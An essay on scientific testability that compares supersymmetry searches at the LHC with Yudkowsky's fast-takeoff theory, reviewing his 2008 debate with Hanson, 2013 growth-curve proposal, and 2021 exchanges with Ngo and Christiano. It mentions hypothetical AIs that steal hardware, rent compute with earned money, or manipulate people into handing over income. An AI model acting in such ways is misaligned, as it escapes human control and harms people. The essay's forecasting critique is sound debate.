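The theory addresses a puzzle about the Higgs boson, a particle linked to the masses of other particles. If much heavier particles exist, their effects should push the Higgs boson's mass up enormously unless they almost exactly cancel. Dimopoulos (2026), in *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980–2000*, a memoir by one of the physicists who built the standard supersymmetric model in 1981, puts the precision required at roughly one part in 10³⁴ if the heavy particles lie at the energy where gravity becomes strong. Supersymmetry gives every known particle a partner with an opposite effect on the Higgs boson. The cancellation is imperfect if the partner is heavier:

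leftover effect on (Higgs mass)² ∝ (partner's mass)² − (particle's mass)²

Doubling the mass of a heavy partner thus roughly quadruples the leftover effect. Constantin, Kraml and Mahmoudi (2025), in *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry*, explain that the effect stays no larger than the Higgs mass only if the partners are at or below about 1 TeV, roughly a thousand times the mass of a proton. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, could produce such particles. Physicists call a theory *natural* if it needs no delicate cancellation, and naturalness was the main reason to expect supersymmetry at the LHC.

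*Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (Sekmen, 2025) reports that physicists at CMS, one of the LHC's two largest experiments, greeted the first data with "high expectations". Dozens of searches for the partners in the data from 2015 to 2018 found no significant departure from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. One search found a modest excess that might have come from a partner of the top quark, but a later analysis with better methods did not confirm it.

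The limits now reach about 2.4 TeV for gluinos, the partners of the particles that bind quarks together, and 1.3 TeV for partners of the top quark. Constantin and colleagues caution that these limits assume simplified models with only two or three new particles. In a fuller model with 19 adjustable quantities, gluinos as light as 1 TeV and top partners as light as 0.4 TeV could still have escaped detection. Experiments are closing other gaps in the limits. *Reinterpretation of searches for supersymmetry in models with variable R-parity-violating coupling strength* (March 2026), from the LHC's ATLAS experiment, covers versions of the theory in which even the lightest partner decays. In one of them it rules out gluinos below 1.8 TeV, however fast or slow the decay.

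Physicists disagree about what the failure implies. *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* (2025) defends the theory by arguing that finding partners at the LHC was "more a hope rather than a rigorous theorem". It argues that delicate cancellations begin to make physicists uncomfortable at 1 TeV but may not become unacceptable until nearer 1,000 TeV, far beyond the LHC's reach. *The Super-Composite Higgs* (2026) concedes that every known solution with new particles near the Higgs boson's mass now needs a cancellation generally finer than one part in a hundred. But supersymmetry could still explain 15 of the factors of ten between the Higgs boson's mass and the energy where gravity becomes strong, and fail only on the last.

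Others blame naturalness. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) treats the LHC result as an ordinary disappointment for a reasonable expectation, and the talk of a crisis as a sign that physicists had trusted naturalness too much. Peskin (2025), in *What is the Hierarchy Problem?*, insists that the puzzle remains because physicists still cannot explain the Higgs boson. *Particle physics* (2025) objects both to the past treatment of low-energy supersymmetry as "a dogma" and to current claims that it is dead.

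The defence that 1 TeV was only a hope is partly right, because the LHC has not refuted supersymmetry. But finding partners at 1 TeV would have strongly supported the theory, so their absence has to count against it to some extent. Suppose that before the LHC started, a physicist gave supersymmetry a 50 per cent chance of being true, and thought that if it was true, the LHC had a 70 per cent chance of finding it by now. The failure to find it should lower her credence to about 23 per cent. If she had put the LHC's chance at only 20 per cent, her credence should fall to about 44 per cent. She can't switch to the 20 per cent estimate after seeing the results, and the recorded expectations look closer to 70 per cent.

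On Lakatos's test, supersymmetry has one real success. Dimopoulos recalls that in 1981 the theory, combined with the idea that three of the forces unite at high energy, implied a value for the weak mixing angle about 10 per cent above the non-supersymmetric prediction. Measurements at the time favoured the non-supersymmetric value, but much more precise data favoured supersymmetry in 1991. Later versions of the theory differ in how testable they are. One allows most of the partners to be heavy but requires the Higgs boson's own partners, the higgsinos, to lie below roughly 0.2 to 0.4 TeV, where an upgraded LHC could find many of them. Split supersymmetry, which Dimopoulos helped to develop, gives up naturalness but still implies some distinctive signals at the LHC. High-scale supersymmetry makes all the partners very heavy, and its main remaining link to experiment is the mass of the Higgs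 boson. The higgsino version is the kind of adjustment Lakatos wanted, although no experiment has yet confirmed its new prediction, while high-scale supersymmetry is much closer to merely protecting the theory from refutation.

### Why we remember the survivors

Copernicus's theory alone shows that an untested theory need not be false. Atomism is another example. John Norton points out in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that for most of the theory's history, atomists had to posit atoms too small for anyone to detect. He considers this a legitimate worry about the theory, but no reason to have called it pseudoscience.

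As with Newton in the bunker, though, we pick such examples because we already know the theories are true. A fairer sample would include every serious answer to a given problem, whatever became of it. One such sample is Dimopoulos's list of five influential answers, from 1978 to 2004, to the puzzle of the Higgs boson's mass: technicolor (which replaces the elementary Higgs boson with a composite of new particles), supersymmetry, two theories with extra dimensions, and split supersymmetry. All of them attracted able physicists, and experiments have confirmed none. When theorists extended technicolor to explain the masses of quarks, it predicted changes between types of quark that experimenters did not observe. The grand unified theories of the same period, which include the SU(5) model, had an annual workshop until 1989, when the organizers named the meeting *The Last Workshop on Grand Unification*.

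Five theories are a small sample, and because they compete to explain the same thing, most of them had to be wrong even if one was right. But an untested theory is usually in the same position. It has rivals, often including some that nobody has thought of yet, and its supporters need a reason to favour it that would not have applied equally well to technicolor in 1978.

Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme, because some programmes recover. *WITT 2020 slides 14 Frameworks*, a set of philosophy lecture slides, records the objection that this allowance leaves his rule with no force.

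The lack of a decisive test is a stronger reason to doubt a theory than to stop working on it. A physicist who gives supersymmetry one chance in ten may still reasonably spend a career on it, because the discovery would matter so much, but her persistence gives nobody else a reason to think the theory more likely.

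## What Yudkowsky's writings of 2008 to 2013 ruled out

The best-known theory of fast takeoff is Yudkowsky's. In late 2008 he argued about it for several weeks with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, later published the posts and some of the comments as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson kept asking what the theory predicted, so the debate is a good place to look for anything the theory ruled out.

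Yudkowsky wrote on 1 December 2008 that he thought an AI would at some point gain capability in a fast, local burst, or "go FOOM". He meant that the burst would take weeks or hours, and that one AI would become far more capable than everything else and could soon invent technology that would take people decades. Hanson had written the day before that the speed was the hardest part to believe, since a growth rate such as doubling in an hour was far out of line with anything in the past.

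### Hanson looks for a prediction

Yudkowsky had argued that most innovations leave the process of innovation unchanged, while a few, such as sex in biology and science in human culture, improve it and speed up everything afterwards. In June 2008 Hanson took this as a claim about history, implying that the largest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He thought the record did not fit, because writing did not cause farming, and the scientific way of thinking had appeared in many times and places without being much use by itself.

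In *Observing Optimization*, posted on 21 November, Yudkowsky replied that it "hadn't occurred to me to try to derive that kind of testable prediction". He doubted that population growth measures progress in design. In his example, a new kind of wolf might use 10 per cent more energy a day and hunt 20 per cent better. It would replace the old kind, but a fixed supply of rabbits would then support fewer wolves. He added that his theory had many parameters, and that he tried to make predictions about AI only when the question looked easy.

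Yudkowsky's point about the wolves is a fair reply to Hanson's test, but he offered no other measurement in its place. Hanson answered that if the theory did not connect to the historical record, he hoped it connected to some other data, because otherwise he couldn't see how Yudkowsky could be very confident in it.

Hanson also had a test case, Douglas Engelbart's team, which in the 1960s built computer tools to help it build better computer tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to outpacing the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky thought that the project was not recursive enough, because better tools did not improve the team's brains. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post of 5 December, Hanson objected that recursion as Yudkowsky defined it is either present or absent, so a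 project cannot have too little of it.

Yudkowsky pointed out that programs that rewrote themselves had stalled too. A compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) can optimise its own code once, run perhaps 50 per cent faster, and never improve again. EURISKO, a program that modified its own problem-solving rules, made a few useful changes and then stopped making progress. He explained that these programs were far too weak to keep improving themselves.

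Yudkowsky's theory allowed for a team that improved its tools and stalled, because the team's brains had stayed the same, and for a program that improved itself and stalled, because the program was too weak. He had a sensible reason for each exclusion, but together they left almost nothing that could test the theory except an AI strong enough to take off.

### Flatline or FOOM

The theory did forbid one thing, which was a self-improving AI that progresses at a pace people can follow. Yudkowsky introduced the idea with a bond. Someone who spends the $10 interest each year has received $30 after three years, while someone who reinvests it earns compound interest. In symbols, feeding the output back in turns

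y = mt into dy/dt = my

and the second equation gives exponential growth. A self-improving AI would feed its output back through a whole chain of such processes. Yudkowsky expected that its progress would either stop almost at once or explode. Only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would let it pass through what he called the soft-takeoff keyhole.

Yudkowsky wanted to say that history already ruled this out, but he allowed two ways it could still happen. The curves might all change drastically just past the part we know about, or intelligent designers might face diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

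In *Hard Takeoff*, posted on 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky again declined to calculate how a takeoff would go and made only qualitative predictions. A reader asked how he could then say that it might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky compared the problem to predicting an asteroid's path. He said that predicting exactly where the asteroid will go is hard, but estimating the size of the small region it must pass through to hit the Earth is a different problem.

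That answer works if the region really is small. Another reader pointed out that m in the equation can have any value, so exponential growth can have any speed. The dichotomy fits better with a more general equation,

dy/dt = c × yᵃ

If a is less than 1, percentage growth slows down. If a is greater than 1, y reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth is steadily exponential only if a is exactly 1, which is a narrow condition.

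But even the explosive kind of growth need not be a fast takeoff. If a = 2 and y is world output, output doubles between eight and four years before the date when it becomes infinite, doubles again by two years before, and again by one year before. These doublings take four years, two years and one year, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. As with the pile, crossing the threshold does not determine the speed, so Yudkowsky still needed a premise about timing, or a reason why the early growth would not show up in the economy.

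Later in December he argued that an AI that takes off at all should do so in less than a week or more than a century. A 2-gigahertz processor performs 10¹⁵ operations one after another in about six days, and 10¹⁹ in about 160 years, and he thought a takeoff was unlikely to need a number of operations within that range. A takeoff lasting five years would contradict his claim.

He himself called the argument naive, and it depends heavily on which durations one considers possible. The range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ covers four factors of ten. About 61 factors of ten separate the Planck time, the tiny unit where his scale starts, from the age of the universe. If each tenfold step is equally probable, the range gets about 7 per cent of the probability. If we consider only durations between a second and 10,000 years, it gets about 35 per cent.

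It is also unclear when to start timing a takeoff. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that people had already been using artificial intelligence for more than 50 years.

### The predictions, with their dates

The table lists what Yudkowsky wrote in these years that bears on the period before takeoff, or on what could count against the theory.

| Date | Subject | What he wrote | How definite |
|---|---|---|---|
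| 21 Nov 2008 | Test on past growth | He had not tried to derive one | Absent |
| 1 Dec 2008 | Length of takeoff | Weeks or hours | Definite |
| 1 Dec 2008 | Self-improvement by early AI | It stalls almost at once, so people must do the work | Definite |
| 1 Dec 2008 | Slow takeoff | Nearly ruled out by history, with two loopholes | Definite |
| 1–2 Dec 2008 | Size of the team | One AI pulls ahead; no figure for how many people build it | Vague |
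| 2 Dec 2008 | Computing power needed | A desktop computer of 2008, or maybe 1996, could run a roughly human-level mind | Definite, but a "very rough eyeball estimate" |
| 2 Dec 2008 | Start of explosive growth | When AI can do AI theory as researchers do, or possibly earlier | Vague |
| 2 Dec 2008 | Earnings before takeoff | An AI might earn enough to rent huge amounts of computing power | Vague |
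| 5 Dec 2008 | Which AIs take off | Most will not | Vague |
| Dec 2008 | Length of takeoff, again | Under a week or over a century | Definite |
| 2013 | Date of takeoff | Probably impossible to know | Absent |

Most of the definite entries concern the takeoff itself. The main exception is the claim that early AI would stall if left to improve itself. A weak AI that kept improving itself at a moderate pace for years would have contradicted both that claim and the keyhole argument.

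The estimate about desktop computers is bold but hard to refute. It is about what a sufficiently good designer could build, so a company that needs a warehouse full of processors may have a poor design. The estimate does show that Yudkowsky thought the difficulty lay in AI theory. He wrote that computing hardware was far more advanced than the theory, and that he would not fear Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge, even on a computer the size of the Moon.

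Most of Yudkowsky's argument about team size was about minds. He wrote that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not like one scientist who has read all their papers and can connect them. Hanson doubted that a small team, or a single AI, could get far ahead of everyone else, because he thought useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. They disagreed about who would make progress in AI, which people could have started to check long before any takeoff, but neither man made a numerical forecast about it in these exchanges.

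The entry on earnings bears most directly on Christiano's complaint. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that is already improving itself, but too slowly to matter. It then finds "an application for which there is effectively unlimited demand" and uses half of the computing power it rents to pay its bills and the other half to improve itself. This could push it past the threshold for takeoff. So the 2008 theory was compatible with an AI earning either a lot or a little just before takeoff.

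Hanson took Yudkowsky's theory to be that a stupid AI would make itself smarter, at first so quietly that the world might not notice. Yudkowsky replied that this was one major possibility among several. Considering several possibilities is reasonable when the future is hard to predict, but it means the theory rules out less. Yudkowsky also gave no probabilities for these possibilities that later events could have confirmed or undermined.

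### The 2013 proposal to test growth curves on the past

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed a test that could be done before AI arrived. Each side would write down a curve for the return on cognitive investment, which is how much better an AI gets at thinking when it puts a given amount of thought into improving itself. Each side would then state which curves past observations had already refuted. Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities, using a nuclear reactor's multiplication factor, k, as a metaphor.

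In an *intelligence fizzle*, k is less than 1. An AI that puts work w into improving itself gets a return of only log(w), and reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. If w is 1,000, the successive values, in natural logarithms, are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so almost all the gain comes in the first round.

In an *intelligence combustion*, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI gradually takes over more of the work, and growth gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. Growth could still become fast, since Hanson expected the world economy's doubling time eventually to be between a month and a year.

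In an *intelligence explosion*, k is far above 1 and each round is short. The AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against the fizzle was the evolution of the human brain. If each equal gain in intelligence had required ten times as much natural selection as the last, a step that took a million years would have been followed by one that took ten million and then one that took a hundred million. But hominid brains grew about fivefold in roughly five million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the one before it. That step also didn't require an enormous brain, since ours is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. He concluded that natural selection had not met sharply diminishing returns in improving brains, at least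 up to the human level.

This inference assumes that selection for intelligence was about equally strong throughout. If selection became ten times stronger, there would be ten times as much of it in the same number of years, and steady progress would be what the fizzle curve predicts. In 2008 Yudkowsky treated the pressure as roughly constant, though he allowed that it might have risen among hominids. In *New report*, his outline of the 2013 paper, he accepted that it probably had risen and listed this among the things an analysis must take into account.

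In the outline, Yudkowsky also took the growth of hominid brains as evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful, presumably because the wiring was improving. His reason was that evolution enlarges a brain only while the extra tissue's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. That growth doesn't show how much smarter a brain becomes if it only gets bigger. This matters for AI because adding hardware is the easiest thing for a company to do.

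The proposal partly answers the charge that the theory rules nothing out. If the last step to modern humans had taken 50 million years, one of Yudkowsky's main arguments would have been seriously weakened. He already knew the fossil record when he made the argument, but this alone does not make the evidence worthless. Einstein knew about Mercury's orbit before he developed general relativity, and the orbit still counted as evidence for the theory. Unlike Einstein, though, Yudkowsky had many parameters to adjust.

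A more serious limitation is that the fossils are evidence mainly against the fizzle, which neither Hanson nor Christiano believes in. The combustion and the explosion are both compatible with brains that improved steadily up to the human level. Yudkowsky got from there to an explosion by adding that an AI can reinvest its gains in its own brain, which neither evolution nor human culture could do. Past data contain no example of this feedback, so they cannot show how strong it will be.

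Hanson had objected to this step in 2008. He wrote that we can describe a new thing as new or as another example of something familiar, depending on which features we emphasise. Earlier kinds of growth had also opened up new ways to grow, so the question was how similar they were to an AI that redesigns itself. Yudkowsky answered that choosing a description that leaves out the feedback loop, and then extrapolating the old trends, was a weak response. He was right that the old trends might not continue, but this does not tell us what will replace them.

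The three scenarios also differ in how much they imply about the years before AI becomes powerful. In the fizzle, faster chips achieve so little that chip makers stop building factories. In the combustion, economic growth rises gradually as AI does more of the work. Only the explosion, which Yudkowsky favoured, starts with the first machine to achieve sustained returns on improving itself. He did not describe the economy before that point, although in 2021 he did put a figure on its growth.

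### What could have surprised a believer

In an early discussion on LessWrong, someone asked how data could ever surprise people who believe in explosive self-improvement. The questioner had heard that the world would change within a few years of the first AI smarter than humans. To the questioner, this sounded like a warning that the world would end within a few years of astronomers detecting an antimatter asteroid on a collision course with Earth. Such a warning gave no idea how likely the asteroid was or when to stop worrying about it.

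Another participant, who admitted they were not the best person to ask, offered two possible surprises. One was a discovery that AI is impossible in principle. The other was an AI of human or slightly greater intelligence that did not take off.

The second is a real test, and a company could carry it out by building such an AI. But the test can happen only at the threshold, because the theory expects every weaker AI to stall. Until then, an observer will see no takeoff whether or not a threshold is near, and would need a measurement like Fermi's to tell which is the case.

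*Hard Takeoff* might have supplied an earlier test. Yudkowsky expected the real explosion when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard AI textbook. One reader replied that if takeoff required this ability, people might have years or decades of warning. But Yudkowsky had also written that an AI might reach it during a cascade that began at a more primitive level, possibly without warning. In the 2013 outline, he called the minimum conditions for an explosion "the great open uncertainty".

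### Capabilities that grew without self-improvement

In 2021 Yudkowsky acknowledged that AI capabilities had begun to grow a great deal without self-improvement, which he called a "weird surprise". He found it unpleasant to learn how simple an architecture could begin to generalise, and how quickly such systems improved when companies gave them more computing power. He could now imagine someone scaling a system to human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement or the other "old tricks" he had once thought necessary.

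This contradicts his earlier expectation that AI would need either deep new insights into design or self-improvement to get that far. In 2008 he wrote that "mainly nothing" happened when researchers pushed on their designs for general AI. But this does not contradict everything he wrote then. *Hard Takeoff* called self-improvement the biggest factor in a fast takeoff but far from the only one, and listed a sudden increase in computing power among the others.

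The surprise also depends on what we mean by self-improvement. Yudkowsky meant an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms, and in 2008 he complained about people who stretched the term to cover farming or science. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it much more broadly, to include cases in which people still do almost all the work. This broader kind of self-improvement can begin long before any takeoff. But the 2008 theory predicted that early self-improvement would stall, which weakens the case for citing it as a success for the theory.

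Yudkowsky nevertheless thought that events had favoured him over Hanson, and wrote that reality had landed well beyond his own end of the spectrum between their views. He has a good case on the complexity of minds. Hanson had compared a mind to a city, which works well because people have got countless details right, and he expected both to improve gradually. Simple designs that became general with more computing power were further from what Hanson expected than from what Yudkowsky expected.

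Hanson also made the riskier forecast that the first AIs would be uploaded human brains. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is less likely now because machine learning has progressed so much faster than uploading. So Hanson has lost some credit, partly because he predicted more.

But a single spectrum leaves out the part of the surprise that went against Yudkowsky. He conceded that, because capabilities could rise so far without self-improvement, it had become more plausible that AI would stay at interesting levels, short of superintelligence, "for a while" before an explosion. If those levels include human level, he now allowed the observation that the LessWrong participant had said would surprise a believer. How strongly such a pause would count against the revised theory depends on its length, for which he gave no figure.

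## The 2021 debate between Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano, and the Mathematical Olympiad bet

By 2021, AI had advanced enough for people to ask Yudkowsky what he had predicted about it. That autumn he debated several researchers in text chats, and MIRI published the transcripts. Christiano and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, kept asking him for predictions that someone could check before a takeoff. They got a firm prediction about economic growth and, after much searching, a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

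### Ngo asks for earlier predictions

In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions, around 2008 to 2015, about what AI could do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered, "not especially that come to mind?" He added that on his model of the future he isn't supposed to know such things, except in a "rare flash of predictability". This is consistent with his 2008 writing, where most of his definite claims were about the takeoff itself.

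Ngo also asked how far GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, was evidence for Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had helped to lead the work at OpenAI, because Amodei seemed to have predicted something like GPT-3 in advance. He said that Amodei's view seemed close to Christiano's. He was not persuaded that the same design would match a person if scaled up to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had. The concession was small, but Yudkowsky was right to base it on a prediction made in advance.

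Another reason he said little about how AGI would work was that he thought stating a true theory of its capabilities would do the world a disservice, while an argument based on a false one would be unsound. That may be a good reason to keep quiet, but other people can't give him credit for a theory they haven't heard.

Ngo then looked for a disagreement about science. He expected AI to become better at research than a person of very low intelligence before anyone built AGI. Such a person still has the general intelligence that Yudkowsky thinks chimpanzees lack, and has a brain built much like Einstein's. Ngo therefore argued that it would be surprising if the abilities of narrow AI reached their limit in the small gap between that person and Einstein. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected the limit was below both, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

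Yudkowsky's view proved hard to test. Ngo suggested giving people at the tenth percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook, so the people should study a thousand online arguments about inflation. Ngo imagined a later model that could hold its own in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky thought a model could do that without being able to do science, if it had read the points somewhere. Ngo then observed that Yudkowsky's view didn't even rule out narrow AI writing papers that reviewers liked, since Yudkowsky didn't trust the reviewers.

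Ngo thought this position was reasonable but said it made tests harder to find. Each of Yudkowsky's answers is defensible on its own. For example, journals had already accepted computer-generated nonsense. Together they amount to a prediction that narrow AI won't do real science, but there is no agreed way to tell whether an AI is narrow or its science is real. If an AI makes a discovery, someone who believes the prediction can conclude that the AI was more general than it looked.

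### Growth before the end

Yudkowsky was much more definite about the economy. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he said he mainly expected growth of 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly "falls over dead". Christiano's test for a fast takeoff was that world output would have no four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Yudkowsky was also happy to argue that takeoff would be fast by this test, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a one-year doubling. He called the point "massively overdetermined".

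The 5 per cent was only Yudkowsky's recollection of the current rate, which Christiano corrected to 3 or 4. He was predicting that growth would stay on its usual path. At 3 per cent a year, output doubles in about 23 years, and at 5 per cent in about 14.

Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting ordinary growth had little to do with how AI improves itself. He thought that regulation and slow adoption hold the economy back far more than a lack of intelligence does. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if approval takes years, and an AI able to build cheap houses would not be legally allowed to build them. An advocate of slow takeoff could accept much of this and think only that the obstacles are weaker. So if growth does stay ordinary, much of the credit for the prediction should go to Yudkowsky's view of governments, whether or not his view of AI is right.

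Yudkowsky was less firm about anything short of a four-year doubling of the world economy. Christiano thought it very likely that the economy would grow by 10 per cent in some year before the end. Yudkowsky said that his model did not rule this out, though he agreed that it would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. Christiano also described a run-up in which companies invest trillions of dollars in AI research. Yudkowsky said that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited". Minutes later he described a way for AI to earn trillions, by persuading hundreds of millions of susceptible people to give up their income, but he made clear that he did not expect this to happen.

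| Event before AI far surpasses people | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| World output doubles in four years | Ruled out | Probable |
| World output grows 10 per cent in a year because of AI | Unlikely, and a point to Christiano | Very likely |
| Companies invest trillions in AI research | Nearly ruled out | Expected |
| Some earlier system resembles the final one | Guaranteed | Expected |
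| An AI product leaps in value | No surprise | Surprising |

The world economy has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year since its rebound from the pandemic in 2021. Yudkowsky's prediction has therefore held so far, but it has hardly been tested, because Christiano did not expect rapid growth this soon either. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post of February 2022, Christiano gave a 25 per cent chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10 per cent before 2045. Four years of growth at 10 per cent would raise output by 46 per cent, well short of doubling it. If he had given a 2 per cent chance that such a run would have begun by now, its absence would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 1.02.

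Christiano offered the 25 per cent as the basis for a bet, but had trouble saying how Yudkowsky could win it. Yudkowsky would have to wait until the end of the world looked too close to leave room for four years of growth, which Christiano admitted was unsatisfying. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky had remarked that there might be some tiny use in being declared right six months before the end. This makes the bet awkward to settle, but it isn't an evasion, because anyone who predicts ordinary life followed by a sudden catastrophe has the same difficulty, even if the prediction is correct.

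Christiano chose four years and one year for his test partly because he thought the historical figures showed no precedent for such an acceleration. A reader pointed out that one set of estimates shows two comparable cases around the time of the agricultural revolution, in which output doubled without any earlier doubling that had taken at most four times as long. Christiano accepted that he had probably been wrong, though he distrusted the estimates. If they are right, a jump that counts as fast under his test is somewhat less outlandish than he had supposed.

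### Precursors, and a conclusion that survives either way

Yudkowsky also said that finding precursors would not count against his view. He guaranteed that, whatever form a fast takeoff took, someone could look back and find earlier systems, perhaps including GPT-3, that "presaged the final system". Besides the nuclear pile, he cited Bitcoin and chimpanzees: no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas had done a tenth of its business a year earlier, and chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of our brain machinery but less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

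Finding a precursor is not evidence against fast takeoff, because the slow-takeoff view requires more than a precursor. Christiano claimed that whatever the final system does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing a little worse. In his view, if one AI could improve itself explosively in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month, and the earlier one would have taken off instead. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how large an effect precursors have, so a list of precursors can't settle their disagreement.

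Yudkowsky then asked what would follow if he were wrong about growth. He imagined a company using an advanced language model to persuade voters and politicians to open borders and permit housing. World output would double in four years, and AGI would arrive another four years later. He commented, "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES."

A four-year doubling would thus refute Yudkowsky's view of takeoff speed without changing his expectation of human extinction. This is reasonable in principle, because the two claims are separate and he has separate arguments for extinction. But if rapid growth would not lower his confidence in extinction, then the lack of rapid growth can't raise it. Anyone who treats a quiet economy as a sign that he is right about doom would likewise have to count rapid growth as evidence against it.

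### Who may claim credit

Much of the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano was about the past. Yudkowsky had written that people who fall for arguments like Hanson's get "caught flatfooted" by events such as GPT-3 and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano, who thought Yudkowsky was including him, objected that nobody can say this without having made some kind of prediction. He thought Yudkowsky's views, to the extent they had implied anything about 2015 to 2020, had been much more wrong than right. He offered to bet on what would happen by 2025.

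They discussed Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model. Christiano expected its value to start small and grow steadily. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He said he might be talked into a bet in which Christiano predicted a path for Codex and Yudkowsky bet on "literally anything else but that".

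Yudkowsky's forecast for Codex is a clear example of a permissive theory. Christiano told him that it amounted to "who knows, could be anything", and that he should therefore be surprised each time something boring happened.

In the comments, Yudkowsky gave a different defence. He summarised his own story as business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, and Christiano's as smooth growth all the way to the end. He argued that both of them would predict much the same for the next few years, because both would extend current trends. If this is right, the Bayes factor for an ordinary year is 1, so such a year is not evidence against fast takeoff.

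Christiano agreed that this was possible, but argued that in that case Yudkowsky should not announce five years later that the world had turned out as he said. I think this is the soundest part of the complaint.

A forecaster may decline to make predictions about a period, but cannot then count its surprises as successes. Yudkowsky weakened his position further when he told Ngo that he could recall no advance predictions from the years before AlphaGo. But the complaint does not show that fast takeoff is unlikely. If the theory implied nothing about 2015 to 2020, Christiano can't count those years against it either.

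In the same debate, Christiano himself predicted that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI as competition reduced its profit margins. He admitted that he had already lost this bet over the previous year, when his other chip shares rose 50 per cent and Nvidia's rose 70 per cent. Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world. Christiano's mistake has little bearing on takeoff, but it illustrates the risk he was asking Yudkowsky to take by going on record.

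### The counter-charge against gradualism

Yudkowsky replied that the slow view could also fit a sudden takeoff. He said that before we get AI that can take off, we should presumably get more primitive AI that can write simple video games and predict how proteins fold. These precursors had arrived as expected, so he asked whether Christiano's view now permitted a sudden takeoff.

Christiano said no, and gave a narrower condition, that at some point AI would make people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three months. Yudkowsky asked whether a program that helped lay out a computer chip would satisfy this if researchers could then write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano answered that the whole field had to move twice as fast, with all its real bottlenecks included. He said "I will have been wrong"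 if human gatekeepers kept this from ever happening.

That is a definite commitment, but he attached two exceptions. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then one day became willing. He also said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if investment jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Both exceptions are sensible, and he stated them in advance, but each would let a gradualist explain a sudden takeoff after the fact.

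A less precise part of Christiano's view is the rule that progress is smooth in crowded fields and jumpy in neglected ones. He explained AlphaGo by saying that a large laboratory had taken over a problem on which individual programmers had led progress. One participant in the online discussion objected that the rule depends on where we draw the boundary of a field. If a small group built AGI with some new technique, a gradualist could say that the jump was to be expected because few people had worked on the technique, even though many worked on AI.

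Christiano answered that the same argument would apply to solar panels, rockets or semiconductors, so we can count how often an uncrowded technique suddenly overtakes the best existing one at something people care about. He thought this was rare. His reply gives a reason to think jumps are unlikely, but it doesn't stop anyone from redrawing the boundary after one occurs.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about measurements, writing that every process has some continuous step but its effects on us can still be discontinuous. When Christiano said that a graph of language models' performance would not jump much, Yudkowsky could reply that a smooth graph may not show the abilities that matter. After a sudden takeoff, someone could probably find a quantity that had risen smoothly throughout.

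The output-doubling test answers most of the counter-charge. Christiano chose world output as the measure beforehand, and it can't be redefined afterwards to fit the result. If output doubles in one year without first having doubled over four years, he is wrong, even if other measures rose smoothly. The counter-charge therefore holds against gradualism as a general outlook but not against the test. But in an ordinary year the test is no more useful than Yudkowsky's growth forecast for telling the two views apart, so they kept looking for a bet.

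### The terms of the Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found something to bet on in November 2021, when Yudkowsky guessed that he was more optimistic than Christiano about AI that proves theorems. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems spread over two sessions of four and a half hours. A gold medal usually requires five full solutions, though four are enough in some years.

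Christiano first thought that an AI gold medal was well over five years away, and he put the chance of one by the end of 2025 below 4 per cent. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put it at about 8 per cent at the time, and Yudkowsky said his own estimate was at least 16 per cent. Christiano, a former contestant, then looked through ten years of past papers, found that gold was easier than he remembered, and doubled his estimate.

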